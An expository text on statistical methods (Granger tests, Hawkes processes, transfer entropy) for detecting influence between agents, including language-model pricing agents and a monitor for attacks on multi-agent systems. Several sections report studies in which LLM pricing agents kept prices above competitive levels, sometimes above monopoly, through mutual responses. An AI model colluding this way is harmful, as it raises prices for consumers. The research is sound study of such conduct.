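Sellers can also respond to a rival without using its price. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants designed algorithms with separate instructions for when they did and did not hold the buy box, Amazon's term for the default offer. An algorithm could lower its own price whenever it lacked the buy box. A rival's price cut would trigger this rule, but the new price would be a step down from the seller's own last price, with no fixed ratio to the rival's. Calzolari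 and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, examined the advertised features of 185 repricing tools and found that 31% track rivals' stock. If B raises its price because A has sold out, the price history contains no earlier price change by A that would explain the increase.

A pricing algorithm that learns does not follow a fixed rule. Of the tools that Calzolari and Hanspach examined, 55% were said to use AI and 27% to be self-learning, though the authors could not verify these claims. Bramante's experiment also included a learning algorithm that started from the lowest price in the market and chose one of five adjustments, from four cents below it to four cents above. The algorithm changed the probability of each adjustment as it learned. Against a commercial AI repricer, it did not clearly favour any one adjustment for most of the run, so it could respond to the same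 rival price in several ways. Its choices still depended on the rival's price, but the ratio of the two prices would not have been constant.

The kettle sellers' agents are less predictable still, since a language model need not apply a formula at all. B's agent might respond to A's price of €36 with €35.90 one day and €36.49 the next, because the model samples its output or because its instructions also mention low stock. If the model instead hands the decision to an ordinary repricing tool, the price history will again show fixed constants. Otherwise, an investigator can at most hope to find that B's price tends to fall after A's does, which requires statistical tests over many price changes.

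## Testing whether one agent's past predicts another's next move

When a target follows no exact rule, an investigator can still check whether the source's past helps forecast the target's next move. Economists call this predictive dependence Granger causality. *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) compares two forecasts of the same series. One uses all the information in the universe up to the previous moment, and the other uses all of it except the past of a second series. If leaving out the second series raises the variance of the forecast errors, the second series causes the first, in Granger's terms. If each series causes the other, there is feedback. The definition relies on the assumption that the future cannot cause the past, and it does not specify how one series might act on the other.

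Granger's definitions of causality assume forecasts based on all the information in the universe, which he called their "one completely unreal aspect." To make the definitions testable, he replaced that information with a chosen set of series and allowed only linear forecasts. The result of a test therefore depends on which series are included, and a confounder left out of the set can still make it misleading.

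The definition also needs some randomness. In the loop between the two booksellers, bordeebook's last price predicted its next one almost exactly, and profnath's prices could not improve the forecast. A Granger test on that trace would not detect an influence that is obvious from the constants. Granger acknowledged this problem and limited his theory to series with a random part.

### Two regressions and an F statistic

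For the kettle sellers, let A(t) and B(t) be the percentage changes in the two prices at step t. The investigator fits two equations to the trace:

```
without A:   B(t) = c + γ·B(t−1) + error
with A:      B(t) = c + γ·B(t−1) + δ·A(t−1) + error
```

The coefficient γ measures how much of B's last change carries over into its next one, and δ measures the same for A's last change. Each fit chooses the coefficients that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the total of the squared errors. The equation with A can never fit worse, because δ could always be zero. The F statistic compares the improvement with what chance would produce:

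```
F = [(RSS without A − RSS with A) / q] / [RSS with A / (n − k)]
```

Here q is the number of coefficients that A adds, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients in the larger equation.

Suppose there are 200 observations, and the RSS is 210 without A and 180 with A. One added coefficient gives q = 1, and c, γ and δ give k = 3, so F = 30 / (180/197), or about 32.8. If A's past were useless, F would exceed 3.9 only one time in twenty, and a value of 32.8 would turn up less than once in ten million trials. (These odds assume errors that are independent and equally variable throughout.)

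The effect is modest. A's past removes 14% of the unexplained variation, and the typical forecast error falls from 1.03 to 0.96 percentage points. Transfer entropy expresses the same reduction in bits. With 20 observations, a 14% reduction would give an F of 2.8, which is too small to rule out chance.

### Getting a result that holds up

The series should be stationary, meaning that their average, their variability and the correlation between nearby values stay the same over time. When prices drift, as listed prices often do, F doesn't follow its usual distribution, so the odds above would be wrong. Price changes are usually safer to use than price levels, but using them can miss a slow response. If B closes a fifth of the gap to A's price each day, the regression should include the previous day's gap as an extra variable.

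The number of lags, or past steps in each equation, should cover the claimed delay. Including too few lags of B's own price can even reverse the apparent direction of influence. Suppose B sets each day's price close to its price two days earlier, and A roughly copies B a day late. A's price yesterday is then close to B's price two days ago, so with one lag A seems to predict B, although the only influence runs from B to A. Adding a second lag of B's own price corrects this. An investigator can choose the number of lags with an information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises each extra coefficient.

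The investigator should then swap the sellers and test whether B's past predicts A. Granger used the term "feedback" for evidence in both directions. A large F in the first test and a small one in the second do not prove that influence runs only from A to B, because B's price may have moved too little to show any effect on A.

Testing many pairs produces false links by chance. A marketplace with 20 sellers has 380 ordered pairs, and if no seller influences any other, a 5% threshold will flag about 19 of them. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00013. This is too strict when many links are likely to be real. In that case, a better choice is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false links among those flagged.

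Ranking pairs by p-value is not enough to rule out chance links. *LLM as a Risk Manager* (2026) ran Granger tests between prices on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of future events. It kept the 100 pairs with the lowest p-values and used a language model to pick the 20 most plausible. In its illustration, the hundredth pair has a Taylor Swift tour predicting US GDP, with a p-value of 0.018. If the search covered 5,550 pairs, the number of ordered pairs among 75 price series, about 100 would have p-values that low by chance alone. A plausibility filter removes absurd links, but a chance link between two related markets would pass it.

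Finally, the investigator should check the forecasts on data not used in the fit. Granger's definition is about forecasting, whereas the usual test, as the later paper *Granger causality* notes, measures whether dropping some variables worsens a model's fit. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), studying whether advertising drives consumption or the reverse, argued that forecasts outside the fitted sample are the best evidence. With the kettle prices, the investigator could fit both equations to the first 150 observations, freeze the coefficients and forecast the last 50. Even if A's past really does help as much as in the example, the equation with A will forecast those 50 worse than the equation without A roughly one time in ten, so one failure is a reason to collect more data.

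### When predictive dependence amounts to influence

An F of 32.8 justifies the claim that, in this period, A's last price change helped predict B's next one, beyond what B's own last change could predict. It does not show that B would have acted differently if A had. The supplier may tell A about new costs a day before it tells B, or A's owner may know that B cuts its price on the last Friday of each month and cut A's price the day before. In either case, A's changes would predict B's, but cancelling A's changes would not alter B's. A small F does not rule out influence either, because an agent that works to offset another's effect can remove that effect from the trace.

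White and Lu (2010), in *Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems*, established when the two do coincide. They start from structural equations, which in the kettle market would give B's price as

```
B(t) = f(B's past, A's past, W(t), U(t))
```

where W stands for outside factors that the investigator observes, such as a recorded wholesale cost, and U for those that nobody recorded. The condition, a form of conditional exogeneity, is that A's past is unrelated to U(t) once B's past and W are known. In other words, given the observed history, nothing unobserved drives both series. If that holds, A Granger-causes B if and only if A's past has a direct effect in B's equation.

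In the shared-cost market described earlier, the condition fails when the investigator has only the two prices and holds once the regressions include the cost. The trace alone cannot confirm the condition, because the condition concerns what the trace leaves out. The best support comes from knowing why A's price varied. If a language model set A's price and much of the variation came from random sampling, that part of the variation cannot share a hidden cause with B's price.

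An effect counts as direct only relative to the series that were recorded. If A cuts its price, a third seller follows A, and B follows the third seller, then a test that includes all three prices should show no direct effect of A on B, while a test that omits the third seller's prices would show one. A does influence B in this case, but only through the third seller, so the influence would disappear if that seller left the market.

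White and Lu's result also concerns Granger causality in general, while the regressions above detect only what Granger called linear causality in mean. If B varies its price more widely after any change by A but keeps the same average, A's past helps predict the distribution of B's next price, but δ is zero.

### Events at irregular times

Regressions need rows at fixed intervals, and some traces do not fit into them. An order book, a market's list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, can change many times in a second and then stay still for a minute. Edits to a shared document also come in bursts. Any row length is too long for the bursts or too short for the gaps. A Hawkes process avoids rows by modelling the rate at which events occur, which jumps after each event and then fades. For two agents editing one document, B's rate of editing at time t is

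```
λ(t) = μ + Σ φ_BB(t − s) + Σ φ_BA(t − s)
```

where μ is B's background rate, the first sum runs over the times s of B's earlier edits, and the second runs over the times of A's. The function φ_BA, called a kernel, gives the extra rate that an edit by A produces after a given delay.

Suppose B's background rate is 0.5 edits an hour and φ_BA(u) = 1.2e^(−4u), where u is the delay in hours after an edit by A. B's rate is 1.7 edits an hour just after A's edit and 0.94 fifteen minutes later. The area under the kernel is 1.2/4 = 0.3, and *Uncovering Causality from Multivariate Hawkes Integrated Cumulants* (2016) explains that this area is the average number of B's events that one event of A's directly triggers. Ten edits by A would therefore produce about three extra edits by B.

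*Graphical Modeling for Multivariate Hawkes Processes with Nonparametric Link Functions* (2016) extended Granger's definition to streams of events. In a Hawkes process, A fails to Granger-cause B exactly when the kernel from A to B is zero at every delay. To test this, the investigator fits the model with and without that kernel and compares the likelihoods. The likelihood is high when the fitted rate is high at the moments B acted and low the rest of the time. Because an ordinary kernel cannot be negative, the standard significance tables are not quite right. A safer method is to simulate many traces from the model without A's kernel and count how often adding the kernel improves the fit at least as much as it did in the real trace.

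A kernel that fades from the first second fits scheduled agents badly. If B's agent opens the document every 30 minutes, its reply to an edit by A is equally likely at any delay up to 30 minutes. *Learning Granger Causality for Hawkes Processes* (2016) builds each kernel from a set of simple curves and drives all the coefficients for a pair to zero together when the pair shows no link. *Hawkes Processes with Delayed Granger Causality* (2023) adds delays explicitly. The background rate μ should vary with the time of day, because if both agents work mainly in office hours, a constant rate will make their shared daily rhythm look like influence. An ordinary Hawkes process also cannot represent an edit that makes another less likely, as when A corrects an error that B would otherwise have corrected.

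The model can also estimate the probability that one event triggered another. In the example, if B edits 15 minutes after A's only edit and has made no earlier edits, A's edit accounts for 0.44 of a total rate of 0.94, so there is a 47% chance that it triggered B's. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the fitted kernel. Newer models replace the kernels with neural networks, and *Learning Granger Causality from Instance-wise Self-attentive Hawkes Processes* (2024) warns that it is unclear how the scores some of them give to individual events relate to Granger causality. The two regressions are enough for sellers who reprice once a day.

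### Language-model agents that set prices

Laboratory markets come much closer to White and Lu's condition than real markets do, because the experimenter fixes costs and demand and can store everything the agents read. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 sold competing products for 300 rounds. In each round, the agents set their prices without seeing each other's choice. Each agent's prompt showed both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, the agent's own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself in the previous round. The agents could not exchange messages and did not know their rival was a program.

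The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. Both included an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The profit prompt added an instruction not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the undercutting prompt added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. With costs of 1, competing firms would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both products would charge about 1.92. Prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts. They were higher under the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price.

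To test whether agents responded to each other, Fish and colleagues fitted the larger of the two equations above to price levels. They added a separate constant for each firm in each run, so that runs with generally high prices would not create a false link. They dropped the first 100 rounds, used non-overlapping pairs of rounds, and alternated which firm's price they explained, which left 2,100 observations per prompt. Testing the rival's coefficient against zero is a Granger test with one lag.

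In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment and the regression with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model. The last column here gives F, which equals (coefficient / standard error)² when a test adds only one variable.

| Experiment | Own previous price (γ) | Rival's previous price (δ) | Standard error of δ | Approximate F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
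| Fish and colleagues, profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 | 0.046 | 5.0 |
| Fish and colleagues, undercutting prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 2.9 |
| Garra, profit prompt | 0.919 | 0.077 | 0.034 | 5.1 |
| Garra, undercutting prompt | 0.829 | 0.165 | 0.040 | 17.0 |

In the GPT-4 runs with the profit prompt, a one-round price cut of 10 cents by the rival is associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the agent in the next round, half a cent in the round after, and a quarter of a cent in the third, if the rival does not react. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a mild form of reward and punishment, which economists have long thought can keep prices high without an agreement. The response under the undercutting prompt is a fifth as large and significant only at the 10% level.

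Garra also found positive responses under both prompts, but the response was larger under the undercutting prompt. Prices were still higher under the profit prompt, so the replication does not support a general link between steeper responses and higher prices. Garra warns that the DeepSeek agents settled early, so the later rounds may mostly reflect prices that had stopped moving. Under the profit prompt, γ and δ add up to 0.996. If both sellers follow the same equation, a disturbance that moves both prices together takes about 170 rounds to halve, while the regression covers only 200. Such a series is barely stationary, so the reported p-values may be too small. In the GPT-4 runs, the sum is 0.587 and a disturbance like this halves in under two rounds.

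The regression also includes only one past price from each seller, even though everything the agents read is on record. Both agents run on the same model and see the same earlier prices, so both may respond to something that happened five rounds ago. The rival's last price would then predict the agent's next one without having influenced it. Including more past prices would reduce this risk.

Researchers can also rerun a program from any point with one thing changed, as Fish and colleagues did with the agents' notes. They reset runs to one of rounds 2 to 13 and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 such replays, prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The replays also erased a second file of notes, so the new sentence may not account for the whole change. These results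 show that an agent's notes affect its price. Similarly, replaying a round with only the rival's last price changed would measure how the agent responds to its rival.

The regression results come from a version of GPT-4 released in 2023. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues reran the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The rerun covers only prices and profits, so it does not show whether the newer model responds to its rival as GPT-4 did.

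In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied whether agents could see their rival's past prices. When two agents on a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 both saw them, prices settled about 22% above the competitive level, compared with 7% when only one agent did. In the one-sided run described in the paper, the agent without the rival's prices stayed at $1.60 and ignored the other's attempts to raise prices, and the other eventually settled at $1.55. This is good evidence that the agents influenced each other through the price history.

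Hiding a rival's prices does not always prevent influence, because a seller's own sales depend on what its rival charges. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. One agent saw only summaries of its own results but still learned to price just below the high price that its rival maintained. An investigator with only the two sellers' prices would see the dependence but might wrongly reject it because the agent could not see its rival's prices.

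It can also be hard to tell which agent leads. Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one and concluded from the price paths and the agents' written reasoning that the larger one led. In the first 344 rounds, the larger model changed its price 48 times and the smaller one 83 times. But once the smaller one had settled between $1.80 and $1.85, the larger one moved to $1.75, explaining that it wanted to stay just below its rival. Influence seems to have run in both directions. Also, when a leader rarely changes its price, a regression has few changes from which to estimate its influence. Testing both directions separately for the rounds before and after the smaller agent settled would show more than one test of the whole run.

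How a company deploys the model also determines which lag to test. Bichler and colleagues found that agents choosing a new price every round from the raw price history could keep prices high against copies of themselves. In another setup, the model was called only once every 25 rounds, given summaries, and asked to set the probabilities from which prices were drawn until the next call. Those agents moved towards competitive prices against copies of themselves. A rival's actions can't affect such an agent's prices between calls, so a regression on the previous round's price would mix 24 rounds in every 25 when the agent can't respond with one when it can. The investigator should instead test whether the rival's average price in one block of 25 rounds predicts the agent's average in the next. If the schedule is unknown, abrupt changes in the range of the agent's prices at regular intervals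 can reveal it.

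## Measuring influence in content streams with transfer entropy

Regression suits prices, because a price is a single number and a seller who follows a rival usually moves in the same direction. Posts are harder. An agent may respond to another's post by repeating it, contradicting it or dropping the subject, and an investigator seldom knows in advance which to expect. Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, measures predictive dependence without assuming any form of response. It is the reduction in uncertainty about B's next step that comes from knowing A's past, for someone who already knows B's own past:

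```
T(A→B) = H(B's next step | B's past) − H(B's next step | B's past, A's past)
```

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, it equals −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 bits for an event that is certain to happen.

Suppose A tosses a coin each hour to decide whether to post about a topic. In the next hour, B posts about it with probability 0.8 if A did and 0.2 if A did not. B therefore posts about the topic half the time, and its earlier posts do not help predict its next one, so the entropy of B's next hour given its own past is 1 bit. Knowing whether A posted in the previous hour lowers this to 0.722 bits. The transfer entropy from A to B is the difference, 0.278 bits. From B to A it is zero, because B's posts do not help predict A's coin tosses. If B instead posted with probability 0.2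 after A did and 0.8 otherwise, the transfer entropy from A to B would still be 0.278 bits, even though B would be avoiding A's topic.

The value also depends on how often A acts. If A posted about the topic in only one hour out of a hundred and B responded exactly as before, the transfer entropy would be 0.012 bits. A low value can therefore mean either that B barely responds or that B responds strongly but A rarely acts. To show how strongly B responds, an investigator should also report the two probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

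Barnett, Barrett and Seth showed in 2009 that transfer entropy and Granger causality are equivalent for normally distributed data. For such data, transfer entropy is half the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two residual sums of squares. With the kettle sellers' sums of 210 and 180, it is ½·ln(210/180) = 0.077 nats, or 0.111 bits. (Natural logarithms give nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.) The F test already serves the same purpose for data like these. Transfer entropy is more useful when the response is not linear, because it can also detect a change in how widely B's prices vary.

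### Estimating it from text

An investigator can estimate the probabilities by counting if every act is a yes or a no, but this fails for text because almost every post is unique. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics*, avoided this problem with a method based on similarity. They converted each tweet into a list of numbers with a topic model, which describes a text as a mixture of topics learned from the whole collection. They then collected triples, each consisting of a tweet by B, B's previous tweet, and the latest tweet that A had posted between the two. They formed no triple if A had posted nothing in between, because an older tweet by A could already have affected B's previous one.

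The estimator compares each triple with the others. It finds the distance to the third most similar triple and counts how many triples lie within that distance on some of the three parts only. Suppose that 40 other triples have a similar previous tweet by B, and 8 of those also have a similar next tweet. Suppose too that 6 triples have both a similar previous tweet by B and a similar tweet by A, and that 3 of those have a similar next tweet. Without A's tweet, the chance of a similar next tweet is 20%. With it, the chance is 50%, so A's tweet helps. The general formula is

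```
T(A→B) ≈ ψ(3) + average of [ ψ(n_B + 1) − ψ(n_BB + 1) − ψ(n_AB + 1) ]
```

where n_B, n_BB and n_AB are the counts of 40, 8 and 6 in the example. The digamma function ψ is close to a logarithm for large counts and corrects for small ones. This triple contributes 0.61 nats, and the estimate is the average over all triples. The contributions of single triples also show which exchanges produced a high value.

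The topic model gave each tweet up to 200 numbers, far more than such estimators usually handle with a few hundred observations. Ver Steeg and Galstyan tested the method on simulated data with a true value of 0.357 nats. Each of the three variables had 150 numbers, all but one of them faint noise, and the estimate from fewer than 400 samples was only slightly low. Real tweets behaved similarly because most users varied in only a handful of topics. An investigator who replaces the topic model with a language model's embeddings should repeat this check, since one agent's posts may vary in most of the numbers.

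### Short records and shuffled baselines

Estimates from short records tend to be too high, because chance patterns look like dependence. If the calculation includes three yes-or-no past steps for each agent, there are 64 possible combined histories. With 1,000 observations, the estimate will then average about 0.04 bits even if A has no effect on B. That is more than three times the true value for the agent that posts in one hour out of a hundred.

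Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2011), in *Information Transfer in Social Media*, reduced this bias by excluding inactive users and subtracting an estimate of the average error. They also divided past activity into a few time windows, with shorter windows for more recent activity. In their simulations, the subtraction removed most but not all of the bias.

A shuffled baseline estimates how much transfer entropy would appear without influence. The investigator rearranges A's posts so that they no longer line up with B's, recalculates the transfer entropy, and repeats this many times. The real value should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones. If both agents post mainly in office hours, a random reordering spreads A's posts into the night, so the real value will stand out even if neither agent affects the other. Shifting A's whole series by a random number of days avoids this problem because it preserves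 the daily rhythm.

Testing many pairs requires many shuffles for each pair. With 200 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. To reach the corrected threshold of 0.00013 for the marketplace with 20 sellers, the investigator needs about 7,600 shuffles per pair.

### What transfer entropy recovered on Twitter

The 2011 study used only the timing of tweets. It covered 3.5 million tweets containing links, which about 800,000 users posted over three weeks in autumn 2010. For each user and follower who had both tweeted at least ten links, Ver Steeg and Galstyan calculated how much the user's activity over roughly the previous day helped predict whether the follower would tweet a link in the next second.

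The researchers also used the links as a check, counting how many the user had tweeted before the follower did. The correlation between that count and the transfer entropy was 0.22, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Still, the researchers found it surprising that timing alone gave any correlation. The transfer entropy was high when a follower had passed on many links, but it could be high or low when the follower had passed on few.

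The 20 pairs with the highest values were all promotion accounts, advertising things like drugs, currency trading and music. The top pair posted identical messages within seconds of each other. One operator probably ran both accounts, in which case neither influenced the other. Further down the list, 600 users, mostly in Brazil, were tweeting the same advertisement for a service that promised new followers. A Brazilian presidential candidate and a news service also predicted each other strongly, although neither had mentioned the other. The researchers attributed this to the coming election, a common cause that the calculation did not include.

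They also simulated the effect of missing posts by generating 500 days of activity in which one user influenced another, then deleting posts at random. The estimated transfer entropy fell drastically. A partial crawl is therefore more likely to miss real influence than to produce false signs of it, as long as the posts are missing at random.

The 2012 study used the content of tweets from one month in 2010, covering 2,400 users who gave a location in the Middle East. Ver Steeg and Galstyan analysed the 770 who had tweeted at least 100 times. They removed retweets and replaced usernames and links with placeholders, so that only the remaining words could reveal a connection.

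One of the strongest links ran between two accounts that did not follow, mention or retweet each other. The transfer entropy was 0.24 nats in one direction and 0.01 in the other. The researchers read all 288 exchanges and found that in 228 of them the two accounts had clearly tweeted about the same story, and the second account always tweeted later. They argued that two accounts drawing on the same news site would sometimes have tweeted in the opposite order, but acknowledged that one account might have had a faster feed from the site. An account with a slower feed would lag every time, so the fixed order rules out only a shared source that reached both accounts at about the same speed.

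To test whether the measure could detect conversation as well as copying, the researchers selected 38 users who often mentioned one another. A pair in which one user had mentioned the other scored higher than a pair without a mention 64.8% of the time, against 50% by chance. This was the best result among several topic models, so the figure would probably be slightly lower on a new dataset. Of the 100 highest-scoring pairs, 20 had a mention, about twice as many as expected by chance. In one of them, one user tended to take up a political topic after the other raised it. The strongest signals came from people who replied in whatever language the other had used.

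The data also show why the calculation must include B's own past. One user tweeted the same appeal for flood victims many times, then switched to an advertisement. At about the same time, another user switched from one repeated headline to another. The first user's tweets predicted the second's quite well, but only because both users repeated themselves. The second user's own previous tweet was enough to predict the next, so the transfer entropy was low.

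Agents that post on a schedule resemble the promotion accounts more than the conversational users. An investigator who ranks pairs of agents by transfer entropy should therefore expect mirrored accounts at the top, and should check for shared operators and shared feeds before interpreting the ranking.

Most accounts post too little to estimate influence separately for each pair, so one solution is to pool them. *Who is driving the conversation?* (Castro-Gonzalez, Chakraborty et al., 2024) did this with 581 British MPs and 8,606 journalists. In a preliminary Granger test, journalists' activity on Brexit and COVID-19 predicted MPs' activity at every delay from one to seven days, while the results for the cost of living and the war in Ukraine were unclear. The paper then used transfer entropy to compare groups of more and less prominent accounts. Pooling makes estimates more stable, but it cannot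 show which journalist influenced which MP, and a news event can still prompt both groups to post.

### CASPIAN: influence among cooperating agents

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, estimate influence between language-model agents while the agents work together on a task. Their monitor sorts events into four channels: messages, shared memory, tool results and runtime behaviour, such as processing time and errors. For each event, it converts the source agent's activity and the target agent's activity into short lists of numbers. It also keeps a running average of the target's earlier activity on that channel, which serves as the target's past. The influence score is

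```
score(A→B) = I(A's current signal ; B's current signal | B's running average)
```

where I is the information that the first signal gives about the second once the running average is known. In effect, the monitor predicts B's current behaviour from its past and measures how well A's activity explains what is left over. It updates the running average only after calculating the score, so B's current behaviour does not leak into its own history. To save time, it replaces values with their ranks and treats them as normally distributed, which makes the calculation a relative of the half-logarithm formula above. It adds less than 1% to the running time.

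Ordinary transfer entropy relates A's earlier step to B's later one. CASPIAN compares signals from the same turn and takes the direction from the logs, which name a source and a target for each event. The logs show that A reached B, and the score measures how much difference this seems to have made. Venkatesh and colleagues use "causal influence" in what they call an operational sense, meaning that A's activity helps predict B's beyond what B's own history predicts. They do not claim to know what B would have done without A.

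They tested the monitor on 2,908 recorded runs, some normal and some in which an attacker had interfered with the agents. The AUROC in this table is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

| Influence measure | Includes B's past | AUROC | Attacked runs detected, with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two signals | No | 0.748 | 53% |
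| Mutual information | No | 0.797 | 60% |
| Full conditional transfer entropy | Yes | 0.908 | 75% |
| CASPIAN's faster version | Yes | 0.906 | 79% |

The largest gain comes from including B's past. The comparison shows that the scores help detect attacks, but a monitor can detect an attack even if many of the individual links it infers are wrong. The scores also identified the agent where the interference entered in 73% to 86% of successful attacks, depending on the benchmark and the agent framework, which is a more direct check of the links.

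Adding shared memory and tool results to messages raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.883. On a public marketplace, where nobody logs reads, an investigator would have to treat every agent that could have read a price as a target, as CASPIAN does with messages sent to a whole group.

### Coordination without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups of agents that could not send messages. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know one another's guesses or the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent responds to this feedback the same way, the total swings back and forth, so the group does better when its members respond differently.

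Riedl tested whether a group acted as a coordinated whole, rather than which agent influenced which. He used time-delayed mutual information, which measures how much information the current guesses give about a later state. Unlike transfer entropy, it does not subtract the information already given by that state's own past. The first test checks whether the group's total error predicts its own next value better than the summed separate contributions of the individual guesses do. The second measures how much of two agents' next guesses can be predicted only from both of their current guesses together. The third measures how well three agents' guesses predict the group's next error, and whether all three predict it better than the best two.

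He compared the results with two kinds of shuffle. Swapping guesses between agents within a round shows whether it matters who made each guess, and rearranging the rounds shows whether the timing matters. He also sorted the guesses into only two levels, high and low, to limit the bias in short records.

Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 with a persona for each agent, and 200 with personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess. On the first test, the combined evidence from all groups was very strong (p below 10⁻¹⁶), but only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, which is less than the 5% expected by chance. The finding therefore rests on small positive differences across many groups, and the test could not reliably identify any single group as coordinated.

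The third test separated the conditions more clearly. The guesses of three agents predicted the next error better than the shuffled baseline only in groups told to consider the others. The second test gave less stable results. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels and removed steady trends over time, the groups with plain instructions and those with personas passed, while the groups told to consider the others failed. When he compared the groups with simulated agents that each searched independently, only the groups told to consider the others passed. He regards the independent-search baseline as stricter and attributes the earlier failure to sparse data. Both explanations are reasonable, but the result depends heavily on how an uncoordinated group is modelled. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) accept that such claims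 depend on the choice of parts, target, timescale and measure.

Because Riedl assigned the prompts himself, differences between the conditions are good evidence that prompts change how groups coordinate. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

### Interaction without influence on Moltbook

If agents on Moltbook influence one another, an agent that comments on a post might write more like that post afterwards. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this with embeddings rather than transfer entropy. For each comment, they measured how similar the commenter's previous 20 posts and next 20 posts were to the post that received the comment, and calculated the change. As a baseline, they repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The changes in similarity centred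 on zero and largely overlapped with the baseline.

They also tested whether agents adapt to votes. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten and checked whether the next group moved towards the best-rated posts and away from the worst-rated ones. The result was about the same when they shuffled the scores. They describe the site as showing "interaction without influence."

This is good evidence against a lasting and widespread shift towards the posts that agents comment on. It is weaker evidence against influence in general, for these reasons:

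- If a post changes only the commenter's next post, averaging over 20 posts reduces the effect to a twentieth of its size.
- An agent that argues against a post may move away from it. If other agents move towards the posts they comment on, the average can be zero even though both groups are responding.
- The comment itself may be a response, but the test covers only posts.
- An agent needs 40 posts to fill both windows, and Li and colleagues found that the most active agents changed least over time.

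Transfer entropy between pairs of agents could detect the first two kinds of response, but few pairs have enough data. The Twitter study of content required at least 100 triples for each pair, and most accounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* had posted fewer than five times. An investigator could instead pool many commenters and test whether the topic of a post helps predict a commenter's next post, given that commenter's previous one.

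### When the number misleads

Transfer entropy can mislead even when it is estimated perfectly from unlimited data. Suppose A writes a random 0 or 1 into a shared file every hour, and B flips a machine between on and off whenever it reads a 1. If 1 means on and 0 means off, the machine's next state is A's bit XOR its last state, so it will be on if exactly one of the two is 1. You would have only a 50% chance of guessing the next state from B's past alone, but you could predict it with certainty if you also knew A's bit. The transfer entropy from A to B is therefore one bit, the highest possible value for a machine with two states.

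Yet A's bit alone gives no information about whether the machine will be on. James, Barnett and Crutchfield used this example in 2016 to argue that transfer entropy does not measure a flow of information from one process to another. There is as much reason to credit B's last state, because it also removes one bit of uncertainty for someone who knows A's bit. Crediting each with a full bit gives a total of two bits, but the next state contains only one.

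Riedl and Rosas explain this by dividing the information that one source adds to another into a part that the source provides by itself and a part that only the two sources provide together. In the XOR case, the first part is zero and the second is one bit. A does influence B, since B would have acted differently if A had written the other value. To avoid wrongly concluding that B copies A, the investigator can also calculate the mutual information between A's act and B's next step without conditioning on B's past, which is zero here but 0.278 bits for the two agents that post about the same topic.

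Transfer entropy can also be zero when one agent completely determines what another does. Suppose two agents, A and B, each set a value every hour by copying the other's value from the hour before. If A starts at 0 and B at 1, both alternate between 0 and 1. Each agent's own past predicts its next value perfectly, so the other's past adds nothing to the prediction, and the transfer entropy is zero in both directions. But if someone changed A's value by hand, B's next value would change too. The two booksellers' price loop was hard for a Granger test to detect for the same reason.

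Occasional copying errors make the influence detectable. If each agent copies the wrong value one time in a hundred, the transfer entropy in each direction is about 0.06 bits, provided that the calculation includes at least two of the target's past steps. If each makes an error one time in ten, it rises to about 0.21 bits, so ranking pairs of agents by transfer entropy would put the less accurate copiers first.

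## Hidden common causes

Two agents that never affect each other can pass both the Granger test and the transfer-entropy test. A confounder that reaches one of them before the other is enough. Suppose a news service publishes a signal z at every step, with variance 1 and no connection between one step and the next. Agent A follows the signal after one step and agent B after two, and each adds random noise of its own, also with variance 1:

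```
A(t) = z(t−1) + noise
B(t) = z(t−2) + noise
```

A has no effect on B, but A's last move, A(t−1), contains z(t−2), the same news that B is about to act on. Each agent's moves have variance 2, and the covariance between A's last move and B's next one is 1, so a regression of B's next move on A's last move gives a coefficient of 0.5. A's last move explains 25% of B's variance, and the transfer entropy from A to B is −½·ln(1 − 0.25) = 0.144 nats. With 200 observations, F would be about 66, twice its value in the kettle example.

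If agents A and B act on the same news but A reads it one step sooner, A's moves can help predict B's even though neither agent influences the other. Testing whether B's moves predict A's does not expose the mistake of inferring influence, because B's last move reflects only news that A has already acted on. The investigator sees dependence in one direction with a steady delay of one step, which is also what a leader and a follower would produce.

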